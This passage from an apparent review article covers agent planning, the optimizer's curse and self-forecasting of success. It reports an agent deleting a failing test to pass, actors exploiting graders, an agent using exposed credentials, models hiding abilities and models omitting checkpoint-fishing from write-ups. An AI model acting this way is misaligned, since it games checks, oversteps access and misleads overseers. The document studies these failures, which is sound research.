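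For most of these models, even those higher correlations largely reflect whether a sentence contains a hedge rather than which hedge it contains. Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as its own phrase. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it hardly changed for one small Qwen model.

This study defines internal confidence as consistency. A model whose hedging perfectly matched its internal confidence would therefore help users see when its answers vary, but it would not warn them about a mistake it makes every time.

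## How does a system evaluate candidate plans, and why can the best-scoring plan mislead it?

The confidence estimates in the previous section each concern a single answer. A system that plans has to compare many options and pick one, and picking introduces another error. The system is more likely to have overrated the highest-scoring plan than the others, even if its scores are right on average.

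### From candidates to a choice

Planning by evaluation has four steps. The system generates candidate plans, predicts what each would lead to, scores the predicted outcomes and picks the plan with the highest score. The predictions come from a world model, which is whatever part of the system estimates the effects of an action. A plan $a$ gets the score

$$\hat V(a) = \sum_s \hat P(s \mid a)\,\hat U(s),$$

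where $\hat P(s \mid a)$ is the predicted probability of outcome $s$ and $\hat U(s)$ is the value that the system gives to that outcome. The plan's true value $V(a)$ has the same form, but with the real probabilities $P$ and the value $U$ that the outcomes have for whoever set the task. The difference between the two splits into two parts:

$$\hat V(a) - V(a) = \underbrace{\sum_s \big[\hat P(s \mid a) - P(s \mid a)\big]\hat U(s)}_{\text{error in the prediction}} + \underbrace{\sum_s P(s \mid a)\big[\hat U(s) - U(s)\big]}_{\text{error in the score}}.$$

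Each part corresponds to an assumption, one about how the world works and one about what counts as success. Suppose the repair agent scores plans by the chance that every test will pass. It attributes the login error to a missing method, but the real cause is an expired security certificate.

| Plan | Predicted chance that tests pass | Real chance that tests pass | Real chance that users can log in |
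|---|---|---|---|
| Add the missing method | 92% | 5% | 5% |
| Renew the certificate | 60% | 95% | 95% |
| Delete the failing test | 99% | 99% | 0% |

The agent will delete the test. It predicts the outcome of that plan perfectly, so the error is entirely in how it scores the outcome. If the engineer forbids deleting tests, the agent will add the method instead of choosing the plan that would work, which ranks last. This second mistake comes from a bad prediction.

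A system can also repeat these steps in a loop. *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (Turner, 2022) sketches an agent that starts with an empty plan and draws five possible changes from a generative model. It predicts the consequences of each change, adopts the first one that raises the score, and repeats the process until it finds no further improvement. The agent may consider thousands of candidate plans this way without ever listing them in advance.

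Many language-model agents go through the same steps informally. The same model generates the options, predicts their outcomes and rates which is best, so a mistaken belief can affect both which plans it generates and how it rates them.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of plan $i$ and $V_i$ an unbiased estimate of it, meaning one that is neither too high nor too low on average. Call the truly best plan $b$ and the plan with the highest estimate $c$. The estimate for $c$ is at least as high as the estimate for $b$, and the true value of $c$ is at most that of $b$, so

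$$\mathbb{E}[V_c] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[V_b] = \mu_b \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_c].$$

The chosen plan's estimate is therefore too high on average, unless the best plan always gets the highest estimate.

The effect is easiest to see when every plan is worth exactly 0 and each estimate has an independent error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The winning estimate is then just the largest error:

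| Plans considered | Average estimate for the winning plan | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |

Real differences between plans weaken the optimizer's curse, because a plan that is much better than the rest will usually also score highest. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) quantifies this effect for three plans. When neighbouring plans differ by one standard deviation of the estimation error, the best plan scores highest 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper mistakenly reported 0.22). When they differ by three standard deviations, the best plan scores highest 98% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.07.

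A post on the Statistical Modeling blog, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse inflates the estimate of what the chosen plan will bring but does not necessarily make the choice a bad one. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the plan with the highest estimate is still the best bet. An agent that only has to choose then loses nothing, but one that uses the estimate to decide whether to go ahead at all, or to tell an engineer what to expect, will be too optimistic.

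The same post discusses decisions that depend on which situation arises. If a plan covers many possible situations, with a choice between two worthless options in each, the larger of the two estimates averages 0.56, so the whole plan looks worth 0.56. Averaging over the situations doesn't cancel the errors, because the agent picks the option with the higher estimate in every one.

If the errors are normally distributed, the winning estimate grows slowly with the number of plans, reaching only about 4.9 for a million. An evaluator that is usually accurate but occasionally very wrong is more dangerous. If it badly overrates one plan in a thousand, the chance that a search includes such a plan is 1% for ten plans, 63% for 1,000, and nearly 100% for 10,000. An overrated plan that is included will probably get the highest score. An agent normally sees only how its chosen plan turns out, so it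 learns little about its errors on the others unless someone checks those plans too.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge of how much plans usually differ. Suppose that true values follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and that the estimates have error variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the expected true value of a plan with estimate $V$ is

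$$\mathbb{E}[\mu \mid V] = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(V - m).$$

The fraction is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the estimates. If half of the variance among estimates is error, the correction moves each estimate halfway towards the mean. When true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1 and the mean is 0, the highest of 1,000 estimates averages 4.58. The correction lowers this to 2.29, which is the chosen plan's average true value. The correction remains accurate after the planner picks the highest estimate because it already accounts for everything the planner knew when it chose.

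When estimates differ in reliability, shrinkage can also change which option is chosen. A reader's comment on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) describes ten boxes of gold coins labelled with estimated counts. The first label reads 50 and is nearly exact. The other nine are very noisy, and the highest reads 60, although each of those nine boxes contains 45 coins. Shrinkage barely changes the 50 but pulls the 60 strongly towards the average, so the first box ends up with the highest estimate.

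The correction works only if the variances are right. Suppose the planner in the example uses 0.5 as the standard deviation of its errors when the true value is 1. It will multiply its estimates by 0.8 instead of 0.5, and its corrected estimate for the winning plan, 3.67, will still be too high by about 1.4.

The planner can't determine the two variances from its estimates alone, because the spread of the estimates gives only the total, $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$, which is 2 in the example. That total could come from equal parts of real difference and error, where the right multiplier is one half. It could also come from very different plans that the system has evaluated perfectly, where the multiplier should be 1, or from identical plans whose estimates differ only through error, where it should be 0. The Statistical Modeling post recommends hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate the spread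 of true values from the data, but these still need information about the errors.

A simpler check is to evaluate the winning plan again. If the new error is independent of the old one, the second estimate will be right on average, because it played no part in choosing the plan. In the example of 1,000 worthless plans, the winner's first estimate would average 3.24 and its second would average 0. But if the evaluator repeats its mistake, the second estimate will seem to confirm the first.

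### Exploiting a learned world model

The errors discussed so far have been random noise, but a planner's search can also lead it to situations where its learned world model is wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which monsters throw fireballs, then trained an agent to survive inside the imitation. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. It survived an average of 2,086 time steps in the imitation, out of a maximum of 2,100, but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than moving at random.

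Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the imitation more random, which made its flaws harder to exploit. With their best setting, the agent survived 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game.

A more general remedy is to take account of what the model doesn't know. In 2011 Deisenroth and Rasmussen introduced PILCO, a method for teaching robots that plans over a whole distribution of possible models. Chua and colleagues (2018) brought a similar idea to neural networks by training several of them and averaging their predictions for each plan. Other researchers then added explicit penalties. A typical penalized score is

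$$\text{score}(a) = \overline{V}(a) - \lambda\,\text{sd}_k\big[V_k(a)\big],$$

where $V_k(a)$ is the value that member $k$ of the ensemble predicts for the plan, $\overline{V}(a)$ is the average over all members, sd is the standard deviation and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose four models rate one plan at 8, 8, 9 and 7, and another at 14, 2, 18 and 6. The second plan has the higher average, 10 against 8. With $\lambda = 1$, its score falls to 3.7 while the first plan's falls only to 7.3.

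Two methods from 2020 established this approach for agents that learn from a fixed set of past data and can't try anything out. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward, and the penalty grows with the ensemble's uncertainty. MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, ends a simulated run with a heavy penalty when the models' predictions differ by more than a set threshold.

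Later work questions whether such penalties solve the right problem. When Sims and colleagues (2024) gave existing methods of this kind a perfect model of the world, the methods failed completely because of errors in their value estimates. These methods simulate runs of only a few steps, so an agent has to estimate the value of the state in which each run stops. Some states appear only at the ends of runs, so the agent never learns what follows them and can greatly overrate them.

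Ni and colleagues (2025) treated the ensemble's members as rival hypotheses about the world instead of penalizing uncertainty. They trained an agent to adapt as it learned from its observations which hypothesis was closest to the truth. On standard benchmarks, the agent generally matched or beat methods that penalize uncertainty. A penalty makes an agent avoid unfamiliar plans even when they are good, which hurts performance if the past data contain mostly bad plans. An adaptive agent can recover from a wrong guess, but only if its first mistake leaves it able to continue.

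### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Disagreement shows only the errors that differ from one model to the next. For a given plan, the error of model $k$ can be written as

$$V_k(a) - V(a) = c(a) + d_k(a),$$

where $c(a)$ is an error that all the models share and $d_k(a)$ is particular to one of them. Averaging over many models removes the individual errors but leaves $c(a)$ untouched, and the penalty depends only on the individual errors.

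If the shared and individual errors for the 1,000 worthless plans both have a standard deviation of 1, disagreement within a very large ensemble is about the same for every plan, so the penalty doesn't affect the ranking. The plan with the largest shared error wins, and its average rating before the penalty is 3.24, the same as with a single evaluator.

Penalizing disagreement between models can even steer the search towards errors they share. The penalty lowers a plan's score when only one model overrates it, but not when all of them overrate it in the same way. In the repair example, five copies of the agent that all attribute the failure to the missing method would agree that adding it will work. They would disagree more about renewing the certificate, so the penalty would count against the right plan.

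Models share errors when they learn from the same data, have the same design or lack the same piece of information. A common way to build an ensemble is to start each model's training from different random numbers, but this changes none of those conditions. Shared errors are especially likely in ensembles of large language models built to save compute, because these are usually copies of one model with small additions.

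### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that some designs give the agent a reason to exploit this weakness. Turner's *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022) considers a system with an actor that proposes plans and a grader that evaluates them. The designers want diamonds, so they make the actor want plans that the grader rates highly for producing diamonds. In Turner's terms, this aligns the actor to the evaluations rather than to diamonds. A plan that would produce many diamonds can earn a high rating, but so can one that leads the grader to overestimate how many it would produce, and the actor has no reason to prefer the first.

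Turner illustrates this with two imaginary children. One wants to do what his mother would rate as working hard, and the other wants to work hard. They behave alike at first. But suppose the mother unknowingly gives higher ratings to anything that involves an attractive gym teacher. The first child will learn to spend time near the teacher, and as he becomes cleverer he will find more effective ways to raise his ratings. The second child has no reason to use such tricks, because they don't get any work done.

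Turner's argument is about what a trained agent wants, so it doesn't apply to every use of a grader in training. An agent that earned high grades while learning may not have come to want high grades. The argument also doesn't require the actor to tamper with the grader. The grader could be a mathematical function inside the agent's own planning, or the answer to a question such as how Einstein would rate a plan. The argument doesn't apply to someone who thinks of a few plans and picks the most appealing, as long as the person wants the outcome and not the feeling of having found an appealing plan.

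The optimizer's curse explains why Turner thinks a better grader would not be enough. An actor that searches for high ratings is in effect searching for the grader's largest errors, so the grader must be right about every plan the actor could find. Shrinkage doesn't help much, because the search would also find mistakes in the assumed variances. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that nobody will do so even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

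Turner instead proposes giving the agent values that guide its thinking but aren't a score to maximize. A person who likes candy has many habits that lead to candy in different situations, and would still like candy after losing one of them. Turner argues that an agent that valued diamonds this way would avoid plans that might fool it, because it would predict that being fooled leads to fewer diamonds.

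### Replies to Turner

On the forums where Turner published these essays, one reader objected that planning against a score is useful, that nobody has a safe substitute for it, and that other people will build systems that do it anyway. The reader concluded that researchers have to make this kind of planning safe, and that telling them not to search for high-scoring plans doesn't help. Another reader added that an AI that searches less thoroughly would lose to a rival that searches everything.

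Turner answered that the essays reject one design, not planning in general. An agent can generate plans, predict their results and compare them because it wants diamonds. Turner thinks searching every possible plan puts a system at a competitive disadvantage, because it has to spend effort defending itself against deceptive plans that its own search produces.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that badly formed values cause the same problem as a bad grader. Shah asks why training a child to value hard work wouldn't instead produce one who values difficult challenges, and so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, if designers mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward an agent for it even once, the agent may come to value pictures. A capable agent would then pursue the wrong goal just as effectively. Shah concludes that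 Turner compares a flawed grader with perfectly instilled values, when the fair comparison is between two imperfect methods.

Turner replied that a system can tolerate more error in its values than in a grader. Two students can both do well at school even if one cares slightly more about grades and the other about learning, whereas a single badly overrated plan can ruin a system that searches for high ratings. Shah disagreed, arguing that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the actor can't exploit its errors. Shah worries that training will instil the wrong value, not that it will instil the right one slightly too weakly.

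Another reader pointed out that the child who values hard work could still overrate a plan. He might read about neurosurgery, decide that it would cure his distraction and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen but said that the child isn't looking for such errors. That difference protects the agent only partly, because the agent has to use the same world model to predict which plans would fool it. It can therefore avoid only the weaknesses it knows about. An agent with good values that compares 1,000 plans is also subject to the ordinary optimizer's curse.

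The exchange is about hypothetical agents, and neither side offers experiments. For systems that already exist, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, says that a system is more likely to exploit a model that checks its work if the system trains on that model's output or understands its own situation. The risk is lower when the system's goal has little to do with the check, and it also depends on how much computing power the system has to find an exploit.

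### Language models as critics of their own plans

Asking a language model to criticize its plan and try again is a form of search in which the model evaluates its own plans. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4 on 100 problems from Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved 40 problems in one attempt, 55 when it criticized and revised its own plans, and 88 when it revised them using criticism from ordinary software that can check any Blocksworld plan exactly.

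The weak point was GPT-4's criticism of the plans. It approved 54 of the 55 correct final plans, but also 38 of the 45 wrong ones. These figures make GPT-4 look like a slightly worse critic than it was, because the process stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so most of the wrong plans left at the end were ones it had approved.

A short calculation shows why false approvals matter so much. If a share $p$ of drafts is correct, and the critic approves a share $t$ of correct drafts and $f$ of wrong ones, then the share of approved plans that are correct is

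$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

Suppose 40% of drafts are correct and a critic approves 98% of the correct ones. If the critic also approves half of the wrong drafts, 57% of the drafts it approves are correct. If it approves only a tenth of the wrong drafts, that share rises to 87%. More rounds of drafting produce more approvals but don't change these percentages unless the criticism improves the drafts.

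Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) extended the tests to arithmetic puzzles and to colouring the points of a network. GPT-4 performed much worse when it criticized its own solutions and better when an exact checker checked them instead. Most of the gain remained when the checker gave no explanation and GPT-4 tried again until a solution passed, so the benefit came from reliably rejecting wrong solutions, and the content of the criticism contributed little.

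Reasoning models, which can check and revise a plan before giving it, did better. In another 2024 study by the same three researchers, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of a version with misleading names for the actions. It was much worse at recognizing when no plan would work. Given 100 impossible problems, it correctly identified 27 as impossible and produced a complete plan, which was necessarily wrong, for 54.

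*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet et al., 2025) then reported substantial gains without any outside checker. Models from 2024, which were not the strongest available, improved on Blocksworld and two other kinds of planning problem by repeatedly criticizing and correcting their own plans. The earlier failures were therefore not a fixed limit of language models. But all these puzzles have complete, explicit rules, so a careful critic can test each step against them and can't be wrong about how blocks behave in the way the repair agent was wrong about the cause of the login error.

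Software repair has no such rules, and the 2026 results from earlier sections are less encouraging. GPT-5.2-Codex was badly overconfident about finished patches, and Grotov and Malykh's gate showed that even useful criticism may not lead to a better plan.

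## Can an agent tell whether it will succeed, or has succeeded?

Scoring plans helps an agent pick one, but an engineer who delegates a repair also wants to know how likely the repair is to work. That probability helps the engineer decide whether to delegate, and could later help them decide when to stop the agent or whether to accept the patch. In most experiments, agents expect far more success than they achieve, although on some kinds of task their estimates still distinguish successes from failures well.

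### Forecasts before and after a repair

The study by Kaddour and colleagues that supplied the login example used 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs. The average task requires changing 107 lines of code across about four files. Three models attempted the tasks, and a second copy of each model estimated the chance that the first would succeed or had succeeded. The second copy could read the task and the existing code before the work, and could also read the finished patch afterwards. It could never run code, because test results might have revealed the answer.

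The table shows the average estimates, with the AUROC in parentheses. The last column comes from a different prompt, discussed below.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before | Estimate after | After, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

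Every average estimate is far too high. Before starting work, Gemini gave nearly every task an estimate close to 100%, so its estimates could hardly be used to rank the tasks. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of estimates for solved tasks were below 30%.

All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before seeing the patch than after. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a patch makes the estimator focus on how plausible the code looks instead of how hard the task is. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the agent started, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the agent might not know the exact name of a setting without looking it up. The estimator that saw the patch judged its logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

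The evidence for this effect is weak. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's AUROC is 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards. The intervals for GPT overlap even more. None of the three differences is statistically significant alone. All three point in the direction of the effect, but that would happen by chance one time in eight.

Asking several models for forecasts before they started work would not have revealed the problem. If an estimate above 50% counts as a forecast of success, the three models made the same forecast on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct. This is lower than any single model's success rate, probably because a shared forecast counted as correct only if it came true for all three models. As with an ensemble of plan evaluators, agreement was a poor sign of accuracy because the models made the same error.

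### Looking for bugs

In this experiment, an ordinary reviewer estimated the chance that a patch was correct, while a second kind of reviewer looked for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving an estimate. One patch, which turned out to fail, was meant to make a book identifier appear in search results on the website Open Library. The ordinary reviewer saw a small addition that resembled the existing code and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The second reviewer noticed that a later step would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

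The bug-finding prompt reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But when most patches fail, lowering every estimate will improve calibration, even if the estimates are no better at separating good patches from bad ones. The prompt also raised the average cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad patches. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the prompt made GPT more pessimistic without making it better at telling them apart. Claude's fell by 8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. These two models may have found real faults, but the differences between good and bad patches are not statistically significant (p = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini).

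For GPT, a statistical correction called Platt scaling improved calibration much more than the bug-finding prompt did. It fits an S-shaped curve that converts a model's estimates into probabilities that match known outcomes. Applied to the ordinary reviews, it cut the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the prompt. It could not improve the ranking of patches, so the corrected estimates were still of little help in deciding which ones to reject.

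The prompt also reduced false agreement among the models. With the prompt, all three made the same forecast on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those forecasts were correct. The number of correct shared forecasts rose from about 11 to about 17. Some of this gain may come from pessimism alone, because a shared forecast of failure is more likely to be right when most patches fail.

Taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the work improved calibration for both GPT and Claude. Taking the higher gave the best ranking for both, with AUROCs of 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude. The best way to combine the estimates therefore depends on whether an engineer needs a probability of success or a ranking by likelihood of success.

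### Doubt during the work

An agent that could tell partway through that it was going to fail would save time and money. Kaddour and colleagues had an estimator read the work when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Average confidence fell over these checkpoints for all three models. Claude's fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its actual success rate of 27%. But the estimator that saw Claude's finished patches gave an average confidence of 61%.

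This doubt was almost useless for predicting failure. Average confidence differed by no more than about five points between tasks that would succeed and tasks that would fail. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on successes and only 38 on failures, so an engineer who cancelled the jobs with the largest drops would tend to lose good repairs. Perhaps half-finished work looks incomplete whether or not it will succeed. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first check to 0.64 at the other two, but this figure is imprecise because there were only 22 successes.

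*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* asked ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so it became better at distinguishing the two at first, but later became worse than it was at the start. Models that reasoned at length before acting gave no better estimates than the others.

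The two studies may have found different average confidence because they measured it differently. Kaddour and colleagues used a separate estimator whose prompt asked about signs of confusion, while in the other study the working agent judged its own progress. The second study also weakens the idea that early estimates are generally better, because four of its ten models, all from OpenAI, ranked tasks significantly better after submitting their work than after the first step.

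### When confidence becomes informative

Late estimates have a much larger advantage in web research. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters on three sets of difficult questions. The agents searched the web and read pages, stating their confidence with each action. Halfway through, stated confidence and four measures based on token probabilities all had an average AUROC of 0.60 or less. At 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. At the end, stated confidence reached 0.85.

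Neither averaging over time nor training classifiers on all five measures gave a much better early warning. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because agents often change direction, which makes their earlier confidence irrelevant. For example, one agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It began by searching for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% confidence. It changed its search twice, and its confidence had fallen to 55% just before it found the right person, then rose to 95% by the end.

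On BrowseComp, one of the three question sets, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, with an average of 8.5 per run. Before the last change, the correlation between confidence and whether the answer would be right was less than 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because steps after the last change are also closer to the end, when the agent has more evidence.

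Confidence at the halfway point was little help in deciding which runs to stop early. About 62% of all runs failed, compared with 68% of those with confidence below 80% at that point. At the end, 95% of the runs below 80% had failed, but this cutoff caught only 46% of all failures. A cutoff of 90% caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the runs it flagged had failed.

Li and colleagues therefore compared two ways of using confidence. One method pauses an agent to reflect whenever its confidence drops below 80%. The other lets the agent finish, and if its final confidence is below 90%, restarts the task and tells the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models tested and on all three question sets. The coding gate described earlier, which interrupted agents before risky steps, also did not increase the number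 of tasks they solved.

Coding agents gave better early warnings. On 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work by typing commands, three of the models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through. Li and colleagues point out that commands change files and have lasting effects, so an early mistake is harder to recover from than a bad web search. The agents also changed direction less often on these tasks.

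At the end, the same three models scored 0.79 to 0.87, while the reviewers of finished patches in Kaddour and colleagues' study scored 0.51 to 0.58. The models and tasks differ, but another likely reason for the gap is that an agent in Terminal-Bench sees the results of its commands, whereas those reviewers could only read code. In web research, an agent also gets evidence that its answer is right when it finds a candidate that matches every detail of the question.

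Confidence scores that ranked runs well could still be poorly calibrated. Halfway through the web research runs, the models' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of those runs succeeded. At the end, average confidence was still 65% and the calibration error was 0.34.

### Probes on an agent's activations

An agent's activations may contain information about its chances of success that its written output does not. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested this with three small open coding models on three kinds of task (system commands, databases and Python), giving nine settings. Each run lasted up to ten turns.

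Their main method takes the activations at the end of each action, apart from the final submission, and averages them over the run. It compresses the result to 64 numbers and trains a probe to predict success from them. A second method measures how much the activations change between steps, for instance by

$$d(\mathbf{h}_t, \mathbf{h}_{t+1}) = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{h}_t \cdot \mathbf{h}_{t+1}}{\lVert\mathbf{h}_t\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{h}_{t+1}\rVert},$$

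where $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the list of activations at step $t$. This distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. A classifier then predicts success from 28 features of these changes and of the path they trace.

One of the two methods had the best AUROC and the best Brier score in every setting. The first method's average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.55 for calibrated token probabilities. A stronger alternative, which tracks how token probabilities change over the run, averaged 0.70, so much of the improvement can be achieved without reading activations.

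The activation methods had the lowest calibration error in only three of the nine settings. For DeepSeek's model on Python tasks, token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.52. Like a forecaster who always states the overall success rate, they were well calibrated but barely distinguished successes from failures. The activation probe had a higher calibration error, 0.040, but an AUROC of 0.78.

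Mammen and colleagues trained these probes on runs with known outcomes, then tested them on other tasks of the same kind. The results therefore don't show that the agent has this estimate or could act on it. The probes might partly be recognizing difficult tasks, which a classifier that reads only the task description could also do. The study didn't compare the probes with stated confidence, which did well at the end of Li and colleagues' runs. Because the main method averages over a whole run, its scores are also weak evidence of how well it could predict failure early in a run.

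### Good decisions from poor forecasts

An agent can make sensible choices even if its forecasts are far too optimistic. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* tested this by offering models a series of nine contracts to write short Python programs. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it didn't. It could solve half of the tasks on average, so accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average. A perfect forecaster would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

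All the models stayed overconfident. Even after failing about half the time, they predicted success on more than half of the remaining tasks on average. Their decisions to accept or decline tasks were close to rational given those predictions, so their losses came mainly from the predictions themselves.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet still learned to make money. Its confidence fell only a little and its ranking of tasks did not improve, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of its offers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many offers as before, and its profit stayed close to zero.

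A model can earn more without forecasting any better. Suppose it can do five of ten tasks, and it gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. It estimates a 90% chance of success on four of the tasks it can do and one it can't, and a 70% chance on the other five. If it accepts every task above 50%, it takes all ten and earns nothing. If it accepts only tasks above 80%, it takes five, succeeds at four and earns $3. Its estimates are equally inflated in both cases, but the higher cutoff helps because most of the tasks with higher estimates are ones it can do.

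A model can choose between options without knowing its own chance of success. To pick the next experiment in a research project, for example, it has to judge which one would be more informative, and each result gives it an opportunity to correct a mistaken idea. As with the optimizer's curse, it can pick the best option and still expect too much from it.

More accurate self-forecasts would also bring risks. A model could hide its abilities by aiming for a particular score on a test, but it would have to know which questions it could answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* argues that an overconfident model would score well below its target, which might reveal that it was hiding its abilities.

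### Tasks that nobody could complete

Some tasks are impossible, however capable the agent is. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) altered ordinary tasks so that a necessary file was missing, the instructions conflicted or a problem appeared only after the work had begun. In one case, the agent was told to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The right response was to abandon the task and give the correct reason.

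OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified the problem in 54 of 64 such tasks (84%) but responded properly in only 26 (41%). A proper response also had to avoid inventing a result, so the gap includes several kinds of failure. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the agent's monitoring was much better than its control. Chen and colleagues cite a real example from OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. An agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorized, but the activity continued.

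Chen and colleagues then let software search for better instructions and control rules, without changing the model. On the tasks used for the search, the share of proper responses rose from 45% to 94%. After a similar search on customer-service tasks, the share of proper responses on 32 new impossible tasks stayed at 25%. The share of possible tasks that the agent completed fell from 59% to 28% because the search had rewarded only refusals.

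When the search also rewarded completing possible tasks, the agent still completed 59% of the new possible tasks and responded properly to 31% of the impossible ones. That is only two more proper responses than before, too few to show an improvement.

### Newer models that underestimate themselves

The models that overestimated their repairs were released in 2025 or earlier. Later models may underestimate themselves, though the evidence concerns general ability rather than particular tasks. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent models to estimate their own scores on a capability index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and their estimates were too low. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, gave itself about the same score as the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave itself.

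The models could also search the web and write code to test their abilities, but they barely changed their estimates. When they did, it was mostly because they worked out how recent their training data was and concluded that they must be newer than they had thought. Variengien suggests that a model's picture of itself may come mainly from text about older models, and only a little from its own performance in training. These are quick experiments, and other explanations are possible.

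Models can also underestimate their knowledge of specific facts. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as stock prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 gave the right answer for 76% of them but claimed to know only 38%. Of the facts it said it didn't know, it got 61% right, compared with about 27% expected by chance. Telling models to answer as if from an earlier date removed most of their claims to know the facts but left their accuracy unchanged.

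A model can underestimate its general ability and still overestimate the chance that a particular patch will work. It can base the first estimate on what it has read about AI systems and the second on how convincing the patch looks. For example, it could believe that models like itself usually fail at hard repairs and still give its own repair a 90% chance of working. The studies also used different models, so newer ones may have become less overconfident about individual tasks as well. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, more capable Claude models were less overconfident on short programming tasks, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

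### False claims of success

A user usually sees an agent's final write-up, which can be more positive than the agent's own reasoning. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and asked them to invent a training technique that would improve on a strong existing method. The researchers compared the results with a technique from a human-written paper that the models had not seen.

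Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain, after adjusting for its slower training and excluding work outside the task. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning them "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its own.

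Owen and Bye can't say how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, the models' reasoning contained a more accurate assessment than their write-ups did, and better self-knowledge alone would not have corrected the claims.

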